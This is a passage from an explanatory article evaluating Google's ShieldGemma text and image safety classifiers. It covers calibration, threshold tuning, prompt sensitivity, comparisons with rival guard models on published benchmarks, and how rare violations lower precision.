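Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose one bin has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, and 85% of them are right. The other has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.70, and 50% of them are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points.

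In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported average errors of 19.8 points for ShieldGemma's 2B model, 11.9 for the 9B and 16.1 for the 27B, compared with 9.5 for Llama Guard 3 8B. They were presenting a rival, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest error at 8.8.

These averages cover seven datasets, and the results vary widely among them. The 2B model's error was 6.4 points on harmless prompts that look harmful and 42.4 on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies. The 9B model was better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on two of the seven, including BeaverTails. The ranking is therefore a weak guide to any particular application, though it suggests that the 2B model's scores need the most caution.

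Poor calibration is common among guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them, not including ShieldGemma, and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on replies.

The usual way to calibrate the scores is temperature scaling, which chooses the T that best fits them to a labelled validation set. ShieldGemma's formula already includes T. With a = 0, changing T can move a score across any threshold except 0.5, so a developer should set T before choosing a threshold.

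Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models, including the 2B and 9B versions of ShieldGemma, to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same reply. This lowered calibration error by up to 40%, about as much as temperature scaling, and their results suggest that combining the two works best.

A developer who only needs to block or allow messages can tolerate poor calibration, because a threshold chosen on labelled data still works. Calibration matters more if human reviewers will read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a violation, or if software combines the score with other risk estimates.

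### What goes wrong

An easy mistake is to use the model as a chatbot and read its written answer. This discards the score, which you need to adjust the threshold.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested the 2B model on its written Yes or No answers. The model passed 94.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 44.9% of harmful ones. Google, by contrast, warns that the text models may be too cautious and make a chatbot less helpful when they filter its replies.

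Both can be true, since Young tested prompts and Google's warning mainly concerns replies. Young's result also reflects the default answer, which is roughly a threshold of 0.5. Lek and colleagues found low scores for real violations, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more violations in Young's test, though it would also have flagged more harmless prompts. A developer should measure both missed violations and false alarms rather than assume either in advance.

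The wording of the prompt affects the results. Young ran the 2B model with seven templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, which fits Google's warning about sensitivity to wording. Even a small edit to the template is a reason to repeat the threshold test.

The second is the wording of the content. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies, then counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed ShieldGemma's verdict. This happened for 53% of the replies that the 2B model had confidently judged unsafe and 39% for the 9B model, but for less than 1% of the replies that the models had confidently judged safe. A small model checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but it may have missed some changes, so some of the reversals may be justified. Still, a high score on one phrasing is weaker evidence than it looks. Fine-tuning the models on paraphrases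 cut the average rate of reversals by 81% for the 2B model and 48% for the 9B.

Custom policies are riskier than the template makes them look. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image classifiers change their verdict when the policy changes. It paired policies that allow an image with policies that forbid it, and gave credit only when a model got both verdicts right. Random guessing would score about 25 out of 100. ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, so it must usually have given the same verdict under both policies.

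Song and colleagues were also presenting their own model, and their prompts combined seven policies, although ShieldGemma 2 expects one. A single custom policy may work better, but the result is a good reason to test such pairs before relying on one.

The evidence for text is somewhat better. Google put OpenAI's category definitions into the prompt for one benchmark, and the text models reached an AU-PRC of 0.89 to 0.91. But most of those categories resemble ones Google had trained on, so this was not a hard test of new policies.

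A developer can check text inside an image by extracting it with text-recognition software and sending it to a text model. This will catch a slur printed on a photograph, but not a meme whose picture and caption are harmful only in combination. Such memes are also outside ShieldGemma 2's scope. ShieldGemma 2 lacks Gemma 3's ability to crop images, so it may miss small details in a large picture.

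Conversations that mix text and images have a similar problem. Checking each message and image separately will catch items that are harmful by themselves, but recognizing the harm in a harmless photograph of a house followed by "this is where she lives, go and scare her" requires a model that can process both together.

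## How well it detects harmful text and images

Google reported that ShieldGemma outperformed every other model it tested. Other developers have since tested the text models on more datasets, where the models score well below their rivals. The image model has had fewer outside tests, and the results are harder to interpret.

### Google's results on text

Google tested ShieldGemma on two public datasets and its own set of prompts and replies. OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 texts labelled for eight categories of harm. The texts come from web pages, so Google presented each one as a chatbot's reply to an empty message. ToxicChat has about 10,000 chatbot prompts labelled as toxic or not. The table gives F1 and then AU-PRC, both in percent.

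| Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Google's prompts | Google's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.2 / 88.7 | 70.4 / 77.8 | 82.5 / 88.7 | 74.3 / 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1 / 90.7 | 69.4 / 78.2 | 82.8 / 89.4 | 75.3 / 81.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 80.5 / 88.6 | 72.9 / 81.1 | 83.0 / 88.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 75.8 / 84.7 | 61.6 / 62.6 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 72.1 / – | 70.8 / – | 77.9 / – | 65.6 / – |
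| GPT-4 | 70.5 / – | 68.3 / – | 81.0 / 84.7 | 71.3 / 74.9 |

The best-known claim in *ShieldGemma* is that its 9B model leads Llama Guard by 10.8 points. This is the difference between their mean AU-PRC scores on the two public datasets, 84.45 for ShieldGemma 9B and 73.65 for the first Llama Guard. Most of the lead comes from ToxicChat, where it is 15.6 points, versus 6.0 on OpenAI Moderation.

The other headline figure is a 4.3-point lead over WildGuard in average F1. The 9B model averages 75.75 on the same two datasets, and WildGuard averages 71.45. The 9B model leads by 10 points on OpenAI Moderation but trails slightly on ToxicChat, where WildGuard also beats the 2B model. Google's statement that all three sizes outperform all the other models is therefore not true of every dataset.

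The F1 comparison also favors ShieldGemma because Google reports its score at the best possible threshold, which can only be found using the test labels. WildGuard has no threshold to optimize. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a paper on a guard model for chatbots' replies, found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points. An effect of that size would account for most of ShieldGemma's lead over WildGuard.

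Google's own test set is weaker evidence because it comes from the same pool as the training examples. Google acknowledges that this puts GPT-4, which had no such training, at a disadvantage. Even so, ShieldGemma's F1 on prompts was at most 2 points higher than GPT-4's. The difference was larger when the models had to identify the category of harm. GPT-4 labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment too.

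### Later results on text

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guard models on seven sets of English prompts, including both of Google's public datasets. The table gives F1 scores in percent. Qwen3Guard is in strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe.

| Dataset | ShieldGemma 9B | ShieldGemma 27B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
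| OpenAI Moderation | 82.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 72.1 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | 69.4 | 72.9 | 53.8 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| Aegis | 70.3 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 80.7 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 83.7 | 84.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 60.6 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 54.2 | 54.3 | 76.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| **Mean** | 70.4 | 70.0 | 79.4 | 85.8 | 86.2 |

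ShieldGemma's scores on the first two datasets are identical to the ones Google published. The 27B model beats WildGuard by about 5 points on average on those two datasets, but trails it by 24 on the five that Alibaba added.

Alibaba reports a higher average for Qwen3Guard 8B, 90.0, because it takes the better of the model's strict and loose modes on each dataset. A developer has to choose one mode, and in strict mode Qwen3Guard scores almost the same as WildGuard.

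ShieldGemma also does poorly on chatbots' replies. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) gives averages over four datasets of 61.9 for the 27B model, 62.2 for Llama Guard 3 and 80.5 for Qwen3Guard 8B. The scores match Alibaba's, but the averages leave out three of its seven datasets. Over all seven, the averages are 65.9, 70.7 and 83.6. ShieldGemma therefore trails Llama Guard 3 by 0.3 points on the four datasets and 4.8 on all seven, and trails Qwen3Guard by about 18 on either set. Lenin and colleagues reuse the same scores, so the three papers amount to one test of ShieldGemma.

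### What explains the gap

Thresholds are part of the explanation. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to *p*, the share of items that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Lenin and colleagues count 55.2% of the replies in SafeRLHF, one of the reply datasets, as unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 71.1%. ShieldGemma flags everything when its threshold is zero, so its best F1 can't be lower than that.

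Alibaba reports 52.6 for the 27B model and 44.2 for the 9B. Unless its sample was very different, Alibaba can't have used the best threshold on this dataset. The same is true of the 27B model on two other reply datasets, BeaverTails (67.6, against 72.9 for flagging everything) and HarmBench (62.9 against 66.7). SimpleSafetyTests, a prompt dataset, contains only harmful requests, so the best threshold would give a score of 100, not 84.4. ShieldGemma thus had the advantage of an ideal threshold on Google's two datasets but lacked it on at least some of the others.

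Scores also depend on the rest of the test set-up. On SafeRLHF, Lek and colleagues report 28 for the 27B model and 63 for the 9B. Alibaba's score is 25 points higher for the 27B and 19 points lower for the 9B, so it is unclear which model scores higher. The threshold, prompt template, choice of policies or sample could explain the differences. Young's results with seven templates suggest that the template alone could have a large effect.

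ShieldGemma also scores lower when a dataset counts content outside its narrow policies, such as fraud, as harmful. The effect was extreme on Alibaba's own Chinese dataset of politically sensitive topics, where the 27B model scored 15.3 on prompts. WildGuard scored only 17.8, despite its strong results elsewhere, and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.6.

Datasets also differ in how strict their labels are. When Qwen3Guard 8B switches from strict to loose mode, its F1 rises from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI Moderation and falls from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. ShieldGemma's results on these two datasets resemble Qwen3Guard's in loose mode, so strictness could explain much of ShieldGemma's lower score on Aegis.

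But strictness can't explain the gaps on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, where Qwen3Guard still scores 98.5 and 85.6 in loose mode. WildGuard has an advantage on WildGuardTest because its developers built the benchmark, but Llama Guard 3 also beats ShieldGemma there by 22 points. WildGuardTest includes adversarial prompts, and Google's training recipe had no step for collecting known jailbreaks, so ShieldGemma's low score there probably reflects a real weakness.

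Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of their own model. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels, 18.1% to disagreements over policy and 66.6% to genuine mistakes by the model, counting some errors under two causes.

These later testers were all presenting a competing product, as Google was in 2024. That may have influenced which datasets they chose and how carefully they configured ShieldGemma. However, Alibaba had little to gain from placing WildGuard, another organization's model, 16 points above ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma probably does perform worse, but by less for a developer who tunes the threshold and needs only Google's four main categories.

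### Other languages

Google trained the text models only on English, but they can still detect some harmful text in other languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 27B model scored 76.1 in English and averaged 61.4 across all languages. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English but averaged only 43.9 across all languages. Qwen3Guard 8B, which Alibaba trained for multilingual use, averaged 85.0 in strict mode.

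ShieldGemma can classify a prompt differently when it mixes languages. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on prompts that mix English with another language, and on English translations of the same prompts. Of the prompts it flagged in English, 39% passed in the mixed version. Of all the prompts, 2.1% were flagged only in English and 1.6% only in the mixed version. In one example from the paper, a filter passed a prompt about a man serving raw pork in a "masjid", but flagged it when the word was "mosque".

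### Google's results on images

Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with three other models on about 500 synthetic images per policy. The other models were Gemma 3, which ShieldGemma 2 is built on; GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model; and LlavaGuard, an open guard model for images. All four received Google's policies. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B |
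|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Dangerous content | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Violence and gore | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| **Mean** | 89.1 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |

The comparison with Gemma 3 is the most informative because Google used the best threshold for both models, so the difference reflects the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised mean F1 by 6.8 points, and the borderline training data contributed to the gains on dangerous content and violence. On violence, GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every violation but scored badly because only about 40% of the images they flagged were violent under Google's policy.

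The 89.1% average that *ShieldGemma 2* labels "PR-AUC", another name for AU-PRC, is almost certainly a mean F1 score. It exactly equals the mean of the three F1 scores, and the leads the paper reports over other models are also differences in mean F1. The number is therefore not comparable with the AU-PRC of the text models.

Google's figures for LlavaGuard are also inconsistent. The paper reports an F1 of 80.3 for LlavaGuard using its own original policy for dangerous content, but Google's model card reports 55.7. The paper gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 67.0%, which is what a model would get by flagging every image, since 67% of them violate the policy. The model card gives a recall of 47.2%. ShieldGemma 2's lead over LlavaGuard is therefore either 13 or 38 points, depending on which F1 is right, though its own score is unaffected.

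For an outside test, Google used UnsafeBench, a public dataset of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images. Google relabelled test images from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories under its own three policies, which left 603 images. Many images originally labelled unsafe did not violate Google's policies. So few violations remained for dangerous content and violence that Google reported false positive rates for those two policies instead of F1 scores.

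| Measure | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit, F1 (higher is better) | 64.2 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 42.1 |
| Dangerous content, false positive rate (lower is better) | 11.3% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 31.4% |
| Violence and gore, false positive rate (lower is better) | 4.1% | 42.7% | 37.5% | 59.9% |

ShieldGemma 2 was clearly best on violence. On dangerous content, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini raised fewer false alarms but caught only 80% of the violations, while ShieldGemma 2 caught all of them. There were so few violations that this difference could be just one or two images. The images came from the self-harm category, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models detect content about weapons or terrorism.

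On sexually explicit images, ShieldGemma 2 still led, but its F1 was 24 points lower than on Google's synthetic images. This suggests that the internal scores are not a reliable guide to its performance on real traffic.

### Later tests on images

In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) used UnsafeBench's original labels for sexual images and got an F1 of 76.7 for ShieldGemma 2, higher than Google's 64.2. They suggest that the threshold, the prompt or the choice of images may explain the difference.

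The higher score doesn't mean ShieldGemma 2 did better. In this test, 683 of the 1,054 images were unsafe, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 78.6. ShieldGemma 2 caught 93.6% of the unsafe images, but its precision was 65.0%, barely above the 64.8% expected from flagging images at random. LlavaGuard, which did much worse than ShieldGemma 2 in Google's test, scored 84.6 in this one.

Panchal and colleagues' results are also inconsistent. They report a recall of 40% for the 257 images that contain text, which means that ShieldGemma 2 missed 93 unsafe images. But they report only 44 misses on the full dataset, which includes those 257 images. The two counts can't both come from the same run, so the test is poor evidence of the model's accuracy.

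Their speed measurements may still be useful. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, ShieldGemma 2 took 1.1 seconds per image and LlavaGuard took 4.1 seconds. A small classifier from Freepik, which detects only sexual content, took 0.016 seconds and reached an F1 of 81.1.

Rastogi and colleagues introduced PLACES, a dataset of 26,139 prompt-image pairs. Students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote prompts for image generators and submitted the results they considered harmful. The researchers report that existing image safety classifiers did not match the students' judgments, and that ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of the images safe.

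Much of this disagreement is probably about what counts as harm. The participants complained most often about stereotyping and bias, and few of the images were sexually explicit. Some showed a breach of religious custom, such as people wearing sandals in an Indian temple. ShieldGemma 2's default policies don't cover stereotyping or breaches of religious custom, so the 55.5% figure indicates how much those policies leave out for users in these places, rather than the model's miss rate under them. PLACES has no matching set of harmless images, so it can't show how many false alarms a broader policy would cause.

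### When harm is rare

All of these image tests contain a far higher proportion of violations than most applications will see. This raises precision considerably, as Google's results for sexually explicit images show.

In the internal test set for sexually explicit content, 39% of the images violate the policy. ShieldGemma 2 has a recall of 89.7% and a precision of 87.6%, so out of every 100 images it catches about 35 of the 39 violations and wrongly flags about 5 of the 61 harmless images. This is a false positive rate of about 8.1%. The same calculation gives 8.6% for dangerous content and 10.4% for violence.

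Now suppose that an application receives 10,000 images, of which 1% violate the policy, and that recall and the false positive rate stay the same:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 100 | About 90 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | About 800 |

About 90 of the 890 flagged images are violations, so precision falls from 87.6% to about 10%. Precision would reach 50% at the same recall only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.9%.

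Assuming that both rates carry over may be too pessimistic. Google's test images are probably harder than ordinary uploads, many of which show nothing close to a violation. Panchal and colleagues also tested the models on 11,685 clearly safe images without people, and each model passed about 99% of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, there would be about 99 false alarms and precision would be close to 48%. But a filter for sexual content is most likely to make mistakes on photographs of people, so a service that hosts holiday or fitness pictures should expect a higher false positive rate. Testing a few thousand of its own harmless images would give the service a much better estimate than any published test.
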